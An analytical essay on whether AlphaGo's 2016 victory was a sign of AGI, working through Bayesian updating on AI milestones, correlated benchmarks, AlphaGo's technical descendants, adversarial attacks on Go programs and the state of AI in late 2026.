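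Concern about other dangers has built up without any single alarm. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and investigated. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence that they were right, and several countries then banned the chemicals. A few biologists raised concerns about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and concern grew until researchers held a conference on the risks in 1975, although some scientists kept objecting to the end. Grace concluded that people usually respond to a danger because evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few are willing to risk embarrassment early. She admitted that this process might not be good enough for AI.

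What has happened since 2017 mostly fits her account. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his views on AI risk had changed as known methods succeeded at one problem after another, including learning Go without human games, and that many of the researchers he trusted had begun to think they should worry too. By 2023 concern was common enough that one reader decided Yudkowsky had been wrong and there had been a fire alarm after all. More recently, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, saying that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways of controlling its pace. Researchers no longer seem to have to hide such worries for fear of looking foolish.

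Yudkowsky could reply that he had allowed for this. He wrote in 2017 that the signs might become so blatant shortly before the end that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years away. If AGI arrives soon, opinion will have changed late, as he expected, but if it takes several more decades, he will have been wrong about how long people would be too embarrassed to make such a forecast. Either way, people can now discuss the danger openly without agreeing on a date for AGI, so the two are less closely connected than he suggested in his essay.

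Grace also observed that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what to do when they ring. A person who has said "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside" has less to explain when they leave. An organisation can do the same with AI by choosing an event and committing to a response, even if others disagree about what the event proves.

### Are the two positions consistent?

In 2016 Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo was a sign, and in 2017 he said that no sign short of AGI would be beyond dispute. These claims are compatible, because evidence can change one person's estimate without convincing everyone. In the 2017 essay he repeated his earlier reasoning, writing that AlphaGo had taught him more about how general current techniques were than about how easy Go was, and that he now thought the brain's general learning ability was easier to reproduce than he had before. But he added that nobody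 knew whether a computer Go champion reliably appears within ten years of AGI.

One passage is harder to reconcile with 2016. He wrote that after the next breakthrough, people would still not know how many more they needed, leaving them "in pretty much the same epistemic state as before". A reader illustrated this uncertainty with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 more rolls at the start, and should still expect 20 more just before the 1 appears, so even a correct estimate gives no warning that the 1 is about to come up.

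If AI progress were exactly like the die, no result along the way, including AlphaGo, would be evidence of how near the end was. AlphaGo could be a sign only if such a result is more likely when few discoveries remain than when many do, which Yudkowsky clearly believed in 2016. The most reasonable way to combine his positions is that AlphaGo should have made short timelines more probable while leaving a very wide range of dates plausible. His 2016 statement didn't mention that range, so a reader could not have told from it whether he meant five years or thirty.

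### Has programming met the description?

Yudkowsky said in 2016 that the next sign might be "a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability". The jump would count even if machines remained below human level, as long as they did things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI.

The first strong candidate came in 2022, when DeepMind introduced AlphaCode, a system that solves programming contest problems. It writes millions of different programs for a problem, then filters and groups them to choose at most ten to submit. *DeepMind's AlphaCode is Competitive with Human Programmers in Coding Contests*, a forum post about the research, describes AlphaCode as the first AI to perform competitively in such contests. Only a year earlier, the best-known system for writing code was OpenAI's Codex.

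In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Aaronson worked through some of the problems and called the results "absolutely astounding". One was a confusing story about singers. The solver had to ignore the singers, recognise four equations in four unknowns, and find a shortcut to whole-number answers. The first equation has the coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each later equation has the same coefficients as the one before, with the last moved to the front. Adding the four equations gives ten times the sum of the unknowns. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives four times the first unknown minus that sum, which is enough to find the first unknown. The others can be found in the same way. To turn the story into working code, a program has to understand the description and find the mathematics. A sceptic could still object that writing millions of programs and discarding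 nearly all of them is closer to brute force than to human problem solving.

The change in everyday programming came later. *November Inflection*, a collection of programmers' impressions, quotes Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades when he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and began directing AI agents to write it instead. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said in an interview published that October that the models were "not there" and produced slop. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* points out that within months he was describing a "powerful alien tool" that was shaking the whole profession.

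By the end of 2025, AI could do far more in programming than Yudkowsky's description required, but it is less clear whether it got there by a discontinuous jump. The programmer Simon Willison described models that had become "incrementally better" until they crossed an invisible line, after which many harder problems were suddenly within reach. Such a jump in usefulness is compatible with steady improvement in the models. Forecasters could compare AlphaGo with decades of Go ranks and ratings, but Yudkowsky named no measure of programming ability and no expected rate of progress. Someone who wrote down his sign in 2016 could reasonably have counted it as passed in 2022, or waited until late 2025.

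## How far should a forecast move when a signpost is passed?

People who agree that AI has passed a signpost can still disagree about how much sooner to expect AGI. The change should depend on how much more likely the event was if AGI is near than if it is far off. If an AI Go champion was twice as likely with AGI near, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance that AGI is near should now give about 46%. If the champion was equally likely either way, the forecast should stay at 30%. However, nobody has good data on how likely the event was in either case.

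### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

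MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides, applies the rule to Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease. Certain eye problems affect 70% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, so finding them multiplies the odds by ten. But only one person in 15,000 has Marfan's, so a patient with the eye problems still has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having it. Similarly, someone who considers AGI within 15 years almost impossible can agree that AlphaGo was strong evidence for it and still not expect it.

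### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. At the start of 2015, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI within 15 years. They think a program has a 40% chance of beating a top Go professional by the end of 2016 if AGI will arrive in that time, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 40/20, or 2, so a win doubles the odds of AGI within 15 years from 0.43 (30/70) to 0.86. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability, which is 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

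Counting possible futures gives the same answer. Out of 100 futures, AGI arrives within 15 years in 30, and 12 of those 30 have a champion-level Go program by 2016. AGI takes longer in the other 70, and 14 of those have such a program. AlphaGo's win rules out every future without one, which leaves 26. AGI arrives within 15 years in 12 of those 26, or 46%.

If no program had won by the end of 2016, the other 74 futures would have remained. AGI is near in 18 of those, so the forecast should have dropped to about 24%. Before the result, the forecaster gave a win a 26% chance, and the two possible forecasts average back to the original one:

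0.26 × 46% + 0.74 × 24% = 30%.

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states a rule that holds for any evidence. The average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present forecast. The essay gives an example from Spee, a confessor to many women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had prevented her from leaving. Since they would have reached the same conclusion either way, neither fleeing nor staying was evidence of guilt. A forecaster makes a similar mistake by leaving a timeline unchanged through all the years when no program wins at Go, then shortening it when one does.

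The rise and the fall need not be the same size. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, LessWrong's reference entry on the same rule, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

Paul Christiano gave a real example in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double his odds from 1/3 to 2/3, so his likelihood ratio was 2, as in the Go example. He didn't give a forecast for the case where AI failed, but under the rule it should have fallen to 23.7%, because 0.08 ×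 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%.

### Why a chess champion was weaker evidence

Suppose the forecaster had also started at 30% before Deep Blue's victory, and had given that victory a 0.5 chance if AGI was near and a 0.45 chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.11, so the victory raises the forecast to 32%. A loss would have lowered it to 28%.

The two chances are close because a win has two possible explanations. AI may have become more capable in general, or chess may have been easier than people thought. The example's figures follow from some simple assumptions about these explanations. Say that a narrow method, such as very fast search, has a 0.4 chance of producing a champion, however far off AGI is. Independently, a general method has a chance of 1 in 6 if AGI is near and 1 in 12 if it is far off. The general method makes a difference only when the narrow one fails, so the total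 chances of a champion are

AGI near: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.50
AGI far off: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.45.

The general method is twice as likely to succeed if AGI is near as if it is far, but most wins come from the narrow method, which is equally likely to succeed either way.

In his 2017 fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect many early successes to be like this. People overestimate in advance how much intelligence some tasks require and underestimate it for others, and AI does the overestimated ones first. He called this adverse selection. If AI did something in 1974 that sounded impressive, he wrote, it was because the task had a "cheap cheaty" solution, not because AI was so advanced.

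Suppose ten tasks all seem to require 100 units of ability but actually require between 40 and 160. AI will do the easiest task when it reaches 40, and observers who think the task requires 100 will believe AI is two and a half times as capable as it is. This overestimate will shrink as AI does more of the tasks, and by the time it does the hardest one, observers will underestimate it. Adverse selection is therefore a good reason to discount the first impressive feat on a long list, but not every later one.

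Tests that are easy to judge may be especially easy to pass with shortcuts. *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that people often replace the question they care about with a tidier one, as when they used chess to test reasoning. A tidy test usually covers a small, closed subject, which makes it easier for a program to pass without abilities that would be useful elsewhere. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. Programs can also pass loosely worded tests without such abilities. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 collection by a simple program called Racter, could have counted as AI publishing a book, though it attracted interest only because a computer had written it.

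Adverse selection can also occur when a signpost has several chances to be passed, because it may be passed in a year when the test is unusually easy. Christiano noted that the IMO's problems vary in difficulty from year to year, so AI had four chances by 2025 to meet an easy set. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, had rated the difficulty of all five at 25 or less. Only one other contest since 2000 had included five problems that easy. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50.

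### Narrow and general methods

A forecaster who knows how a program won can learn more than one who knows only that it won. In the chess example, if a general method succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the forecast rises to 46%. If a narrow method wins and no general method has managed it, the ratio is

(5/6) / (11/12) = 0.91,

and the forecast falls to 28%. That is the same figure as if no program had won, because in both cases the only news about AGI is that no general method has succeeded. Under these assumptions, someone who learned in 1997 that Deep Blue relied on chess chips and a handmade scoring formula should have become slightly less confident that AGI was near.

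AlphaGo falls between the two, since it combined general learning with a tree search suited mainly to board games. Yudkowsky put it nearer the general end. A participant in *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), an online discussion of DeepMind's announcement, objected that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people thought that searching through many possibilities was fundamental to intelligence, so a similar argument would have made those victories signs of AGI too. Go programs had also reached strong amateur level with Monte Carlo tree search, and amateurs use the same kind of brain as professionals. If matching a human player showed that a program had captured how the brain learns, those programs would already have shown it.

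This is a good objection to inferring a general method from the game alone. It is weaker against the rest of Yudkowsky's case, because by 2016 neural networks had also learned to play dozens of Atari games and could recognise images well, whereas chess search had carried over to little else. The objector replied to such evidence by listing things people do that neural networks could not then do without extensive engineering for each task, such as learning from a single example.

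Another participant thought the result showed that AI could learn to do any human task better than people, given enough training data. But a Go program can produce its own data by playing itself, and most tasks don't allow this. A sceptic pointed out that data from the 1950s may no longer be relevant for modelling the US economy. How far AlphaGo should have moved a forecast therefore depended partly on how much human work a program could practise as easily as Go.

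Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* made a similar distinction. It treated a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for proofs, as the least informative possibility, because AlphaProof might find brute-force solutions that people would not. A medal for a language model would have shown that such models were getting better at proofs. The most interesting result would have been a creative solution, whatever the medal.

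### When the date is the evidence

By 2014 many people who worked on computer Go were sure that a program would eventually beat the best players. For someone who is certain of this, the likelihood ratio of "a program becomes Go champion at some point" is 1, so only the date of the event can change their forecast. The next table extends the first Go example to such a forecaster. "Near" means within 15 years of 2015.

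| Program becomes Go champion | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far off | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2016 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 46% |
| 2017–2025 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 30% |
| After 2025 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |

This forecaster would have stayed at 30% if a champion Go program had arrived roughly when Coulom and Bostrom expected, and would have moved to a longer timeline if it had arrived late.

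Early arrival is weaker evidence if it has an explanation unrelated to AGI, such as the extra hardware and staff that Brundage pointed to. If DeepMind would have made this effort however far off AGI was, and the effort adds 0.2 to the chance of an early win in both cases, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the forecast rises to 39% instead of 46%. However, companies may spend more on AI when their researchers think it is close to being very useful, and in that case the spending is some evidence too.

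Forecasters should also take account of the progress they expect before it happens. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2023 about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many people became more worried each time a company released a better model, although they could have predicted that better models were coming. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself when he saw a paper about 25 artificial agents living in a simulated town. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have said that such a paper was very likely to appear.

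Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A forecaster at 30% who was 60% sure of reaching 60% would have an average future forecast of at least 0.6 × 60%, or 36%, and should raise the present one. A forecaster can still reasonably think a move in one direction is more likely than a move in the other. In the Go example, the forecaster thinks a win by 2016 is unlikely, so they give a 74% probability to a small fall.

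Passing a signpost should move a forecast less if earlier progress had already made it expected, as Epoch AI's assessment of the 2025 IMO shows. Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025 a Google language model solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad. The hardest problem the gold medal systems solved at the 2025 IMO was rated only 25. Their failure on the problem rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress, because it was much harder than anything AI had solved before. Epoch AI still counted the result as evidence that the models had become more reliable, since they had only one attempt at each problem and their five proofs contained no logical gaps.

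Christiano's planned rise from 25% to 40% is consistent with this. He was comparing 2025 with what he knew in early 2022, while Epoch AI's baseline was what people knew a few weeks before the contest. Someone who accepted Christiano's numbers and followed the news in between should have made most of the increase before either company announced a medal.

### Counting the same evidence twice

MIT OpenCourseWare notes that multiplying the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence works only if they are conditionally independent. This means that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one does not make the other more or less likely. Signposts with a common cause usually fail this condition.

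Suppose that learning to play Atari games and winning at Go each have a probability of 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far off. If they were conditionally independent, seeing both would give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 and raise the forecast from 30% to 63%.

But both DQN and AlphaGo depended on neural networks that learn well from experience. Once DeepMind had such networks for Atari, success at Go was likely even if AGI was far off. After the Atari result, the chance of winning at Go might be 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is not. The Atari result would still have a ratio of 2, but the Go result would have a ratio of only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.29, which raises the forecast to 49%. If the Atari result had made success at Go certain whether or not AGI was near, the Go result would have added nothing and the forecast would have stayed at 46%.

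A forecaster who treats the two results as independent therefore ends up 14 percentage points too high, and a longer list makes the error larger. Yudkowsky's three signs, with a ratio of 2 each and no allowance for a common cause, would raise a forecast from 30% to 77%. One participant in *[Link] AlphaGo* saw the problem in January 2016. They thought AlphaGo was no more of a sign of AGI than neural networks' success at recognising images in 2012, because both used the same kind of network to find patterns in large amounts of data.

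Experiments suggest that people find this sort of correction hard to make. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people treat overlapping information as if it were separate, so their beliefs swing too far. The paper's main example is the news media, where several reports may repeat the same story. In the same way, ten articles about AlphaGo are evidence of only one result.

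Recent signposts overlap even more than Atari and Go did, because the same language models take most of the tests. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks well. A forecaster who sees AI pass a mathematics signpost and a programming signpost in the same year may therefore be counting the same improvement twice.

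These correlations compare models with one another and don't directly measure how likely two signposts are to appear together if AGI is near or far off, but they are still a good reason not to multiply the ratios. They also suggest that one result from a modern language model can be more informative than a chess victory was in 1997. A language model that does unusually well on one benchmark probably does well on others, while Deep Blue's win gave no reason to expect progress in anything besides chess.

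### Where do the likelihoods come from?

In medicine, doctors can estimate a likelihood ratio by counting how many people with and without a disease have a given symptom. Nobody can do this for AlphaGo. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the statistics would have to come from something like a thousand Earths with similar histories, and we have seen only one. The 0.4 and 0.2 in the example are guesses, and different guesses give very different results:

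| Chance of a win by 2016 if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far off | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after a win | Forecast after no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 36% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 46% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 68% | 19% |

How far a forecast should move also depends on where it starts. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a forecaster who starts at 5% rises to about 10%, and one who starts at 60% rises to 75%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether AGI is likely.

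Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in this way over AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky called it "an element of evidence" that AI would not need many complicated, specialised parts. Hanson replied that computer scientists had long been finding simple tools that did superhuman work on particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that he had always expected them to find more. He thought AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool and about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1. Neither gave numbers, so readers could see that they disagreed but not by how much.

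Researchers can ask forecasters for such numbers. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight highly skilled forecasters how various events would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers scored each event by how far it could be expected to move the forecast, given how likely the event was. Applied to the invented Go figures, this kind of calculation gives an average movement of 8.4 percentage points, up or down, compared with 2.1 for chess. Christiano's IMO bet had the same likelihood ratio as Go but gives only 2.4, because he thought a gold medal was so unlikely.

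Popular questions from forecasting websites scored poorly on a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be. The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response scored 6.34%. McCaslin and colleagues had only eight forecasters for most questions, and an event that is weak evidence about extinction might be stronger evidence about when AGI will arrive. But their results do show that a question can attract many forecasters even if its answer would not change their minds.

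Even rough guesses rule out some conclusions. A probability can't exceed 1, so someone who gave a Go victory at least a 0.2 chance with AGI far off can't have a likelihood ratio above 5. If they started at 30%, AlphaGo alone could not justify a forecast above 68%. The guesses must also be consistent with how likely the forecaster thought a win was beforehand. The main example implies a 26% chance of a win by the end of 2016, so anyone who had publicly given it 5% would have to use lower figures. And a forecaster who says AlphaGo's win was no evidence about when AGI will arrive has to believe that an early victory by a learning program was just as likely with AGI a century away as with AGI 15 years away.

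## Did AlphaGo prove to be a ten-year sign?

AGI did not arrive within ten years of AlphaGo. DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016 and the match against Lee Sedol took place that March, so the ten years ended in early 2026, when even DeepMind still described AGI as a goal. By the end of 2026, however, some forecasters expected AGI within a year or two.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaGo was "a sign of AGI in 10 years or less" and replied that nobody could know, so the outcome doesn't count against him. But he took AlphaGo seriously because its methods looked fairly general, and there are now ten years of evidence about what else they could do.

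### From Go to mathematics

DeepMind spent the next four years removing the parts of AlphaGo that were specific to Go. The blog post *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces the sequence. AlphaGo Zero dropped the training on human games in 2017. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in 2018. MuZero extended it to Atari games in 2020, without being given the rules.

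AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples because it could learn from its own search, which chose better moves than its network did alone. The network gave each move a probability, and the search then tried moves out, focusing on those that turned out well. If the network gave a move 10% and the search devoted 40% of its effort to it, training pushed the network's figure towards 40%, so the next search started from a better guess. The network also learned to predict who would win. Over millions of games, this process took AlphaGo Zero from random to superhuman play.

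The same loop worked for chess. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours and beat the best specialised programs of the time. IBM's team had spent most of a year improving Deep Blue's scoring formula by hand.

AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search had to compute which position follows each move. MuZero learned a substitute for the rules, a network that takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts what matters about the result, such as the reward and the chance of winning. It then searches through these predictions instead of real positions.

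Mathematics suited these methods because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language as reliably as it can score a finished game of Go. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing such proofs, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's way of learning and searching. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached the silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

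Since then, companies have applied reinforcement learning to general language models on a large scale. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. AlphaGo's policy network improved through self-play in much the same way. Hassabis says the version of Google's Gemini that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad used an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

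### Language models came from elsewhere

These language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, not to play games. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that made this work well, in 2017 for translation. Shannon had hoped in 1950 that work on chess would lead to harder problems such as translation, but this advance came from work on translation itself.

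AlphaGo did not show where general ability would come from. A language model can discuss contract law and write a program because people have written a great deal about both. A program that only plays Go against itself learns nothing about either, however long it plays. Even the jump in programming that Yudkowsky named as the next sign came mainly from models trained on text and code. Dean does not count AlphaCode as a conceptual descendant of AlphaGo, despite its name.

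The original AlphaGo was trained more like the AI of 2026 than the successors that learned without human games were. It first imitated people and then improved by trial and error. Dean reports that, without search, the network that only imitated people won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, while the network that had gone on to play against itself won 85%. Language models learn in the same order, first from human writing and then from problems with answers that a computer can check. The companies building general models came to depend on more human writing than anyone could read in many lifetimes, although AlphaGo Zero had suggested that human examples were unnecessary.

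This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo's method would obviously not scale to AGI. Dean's description supports his view that existing techniques were more general than he had expected. She writes that AlphaGo combined fairly standard pieces "at a very large scale and with a lot of careful engineering", which is also a fair description of a language model. So AlphaGo was a good sign of how much known methods could do with more computing power, but a poor guide to where they would do it, because most of the important results after 2016 came outside games.

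### What did AlphaGo lead to?

The most famous moment of the match with Lee was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Its imitation network estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a strong human would play there. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," Lee said.

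Hassabis describes this move as the start of a path to AGI. He writes that AlphaGo's win began the modern era of AI and showed that the technology was ready for science. DeepMind then worked on predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its AlphaFold system solved that problem in 2020 and later predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of a Nobel Prize for this work. Hassabis also connects AlphaGo with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms by writing code, and with the reasoning of the latest Gemini models.

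He has an obvious interest in this story, since he runs the company that built AlphaGo and now sells Gemini, and the essay traces its current products back to a celebrated victory. Dean has less at stake, although she teaches reinforcement learning, the field AlphaGo made famous. She does not think AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve inherited AlphaGo's ideas. She is clearly right about AlphaFold's method, since AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures scientists had already worked out, not by playing anything like a game. The success at Go may still have given DeepMind the confidence and the money to attempt AlphaFold.

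Dean's list of AlphaGo's direct descendants outside games is shorter and more modest. MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and memory allocation on chips by about as much. Versions of AlphaGo's method specialised for a single problem brought gains of 5% to 30% in areas such as chip layout and data sorting. These are valuable improvements on problems that, like games, have an exact score and allow easy practice. Mathematics is the only field where AlphaGo's influence looks large, and DeepMind had to add a language model to achieve that.

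### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

The success in Go itself was also less complete than it looked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary started with random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it won.

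The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and then passed as well, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules. Once Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

The researchers then trained another program to play against KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

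The adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a match record from FAR AI, the research organisation that ran much of the project. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they assume all players belong on a single scale. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, which by the Elo formula would place it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to a novice would place it far below any professional.

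People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, who is one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would let a top human player beat almost anyone almost every time. Other players have used the same attack against several other leading Go programs. Nobody could try it on AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate project in which an adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games.

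KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the trap. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* reports a similar result for a later KataGo network. The table shows how often the attackers won. A "visit" is one pass of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a longer search before each move.

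| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | Original adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original adversary | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Adversary after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Adversary after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
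| December 2023 | New adversary | 65,536 | 27% |

Some of these figures come from only 40 or 50 games, but longer searches clearly helped KataGo without making it safe. KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three more thorough defences: practice on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. All three failed against attackers that could train against the defended program. The first defence, for example, cut the original adversary's win rate to zero, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training. However, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that defending against any one fixed attack was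 quick and easy, and the newer attacks were harder to find.

Yudkowsky's phrase from 2016, "superhuman with bugs", describes KataGo well. Wins against professionals showed that such programs play superbly in the positions strong players reach, but not how they would cope with positions no sensible opponent would aim for. A person who lost a ring of stones like this would watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's network stays fixed while it plays, so the adversary could win the same way hundreds of times in a row. A forecaster who took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that machines had fully mastered even one human skill would have been wrong. An AI that does nearly all intellectual work would have to deal with odd situations, and sometimes with people trying to fool it.

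### Where AI stood in December 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that people had been unable to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Progress was still uneven. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

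Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, that Google DeepMind thought AGI was close. Hassabis and two colleagues introduced the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the consequences of AGI, with the words "As we near AGI". Two months later, in one of the institute's essays, *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) was already considering how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

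*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive that year.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought much more was missing. He said on a podcast, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that they stop learning once their training ends. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any AI or simulation of it, so an AI has to keep correcting itself from experience. In 2026 they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such an AI. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that they want it to run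 on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

Sutton's plan for AI to learn from experience instead of from people is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to a language model. But AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulation of its world, because the rules of Go describe everything that can happen in a game. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much AlphaGo's success depended on that simulation. AGI may be near if language models can learn what they lack from further training on tasks with checkable answers. But they may instead need a way of learning on the job that nobody has yet made work at scale. In that case, the recent results in mathematics are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since mathematics has exact rules too.

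### The verdict after ten years

On a strict reading, AlphaGo was not a ten-year sign, because by early 2026 no AI could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis wrote that AGI would need to combine Gemini's understanding of the world with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools. It would also need to be inventive enough to find new moves in a game and to create a game as deep and elegant as Go. Because he had good reason to present AGI as near, his list of what was missing is more believable than his account of what AlphaGo had led to.

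On a loose reading, AGI only has to arrive soon after the ten years, so scoring the prediction requires defining "soon". If it means within fifteen years of the match, the deadline is March 2031. On the evidence of late 2026, AGI seems more likely than not to arrive by then, though it might well not if Sutton is right. The starting point is also debatable. Counting from Ke Jie's defeat instead of Lee's moves the strict ten-year deadline to May 2027.

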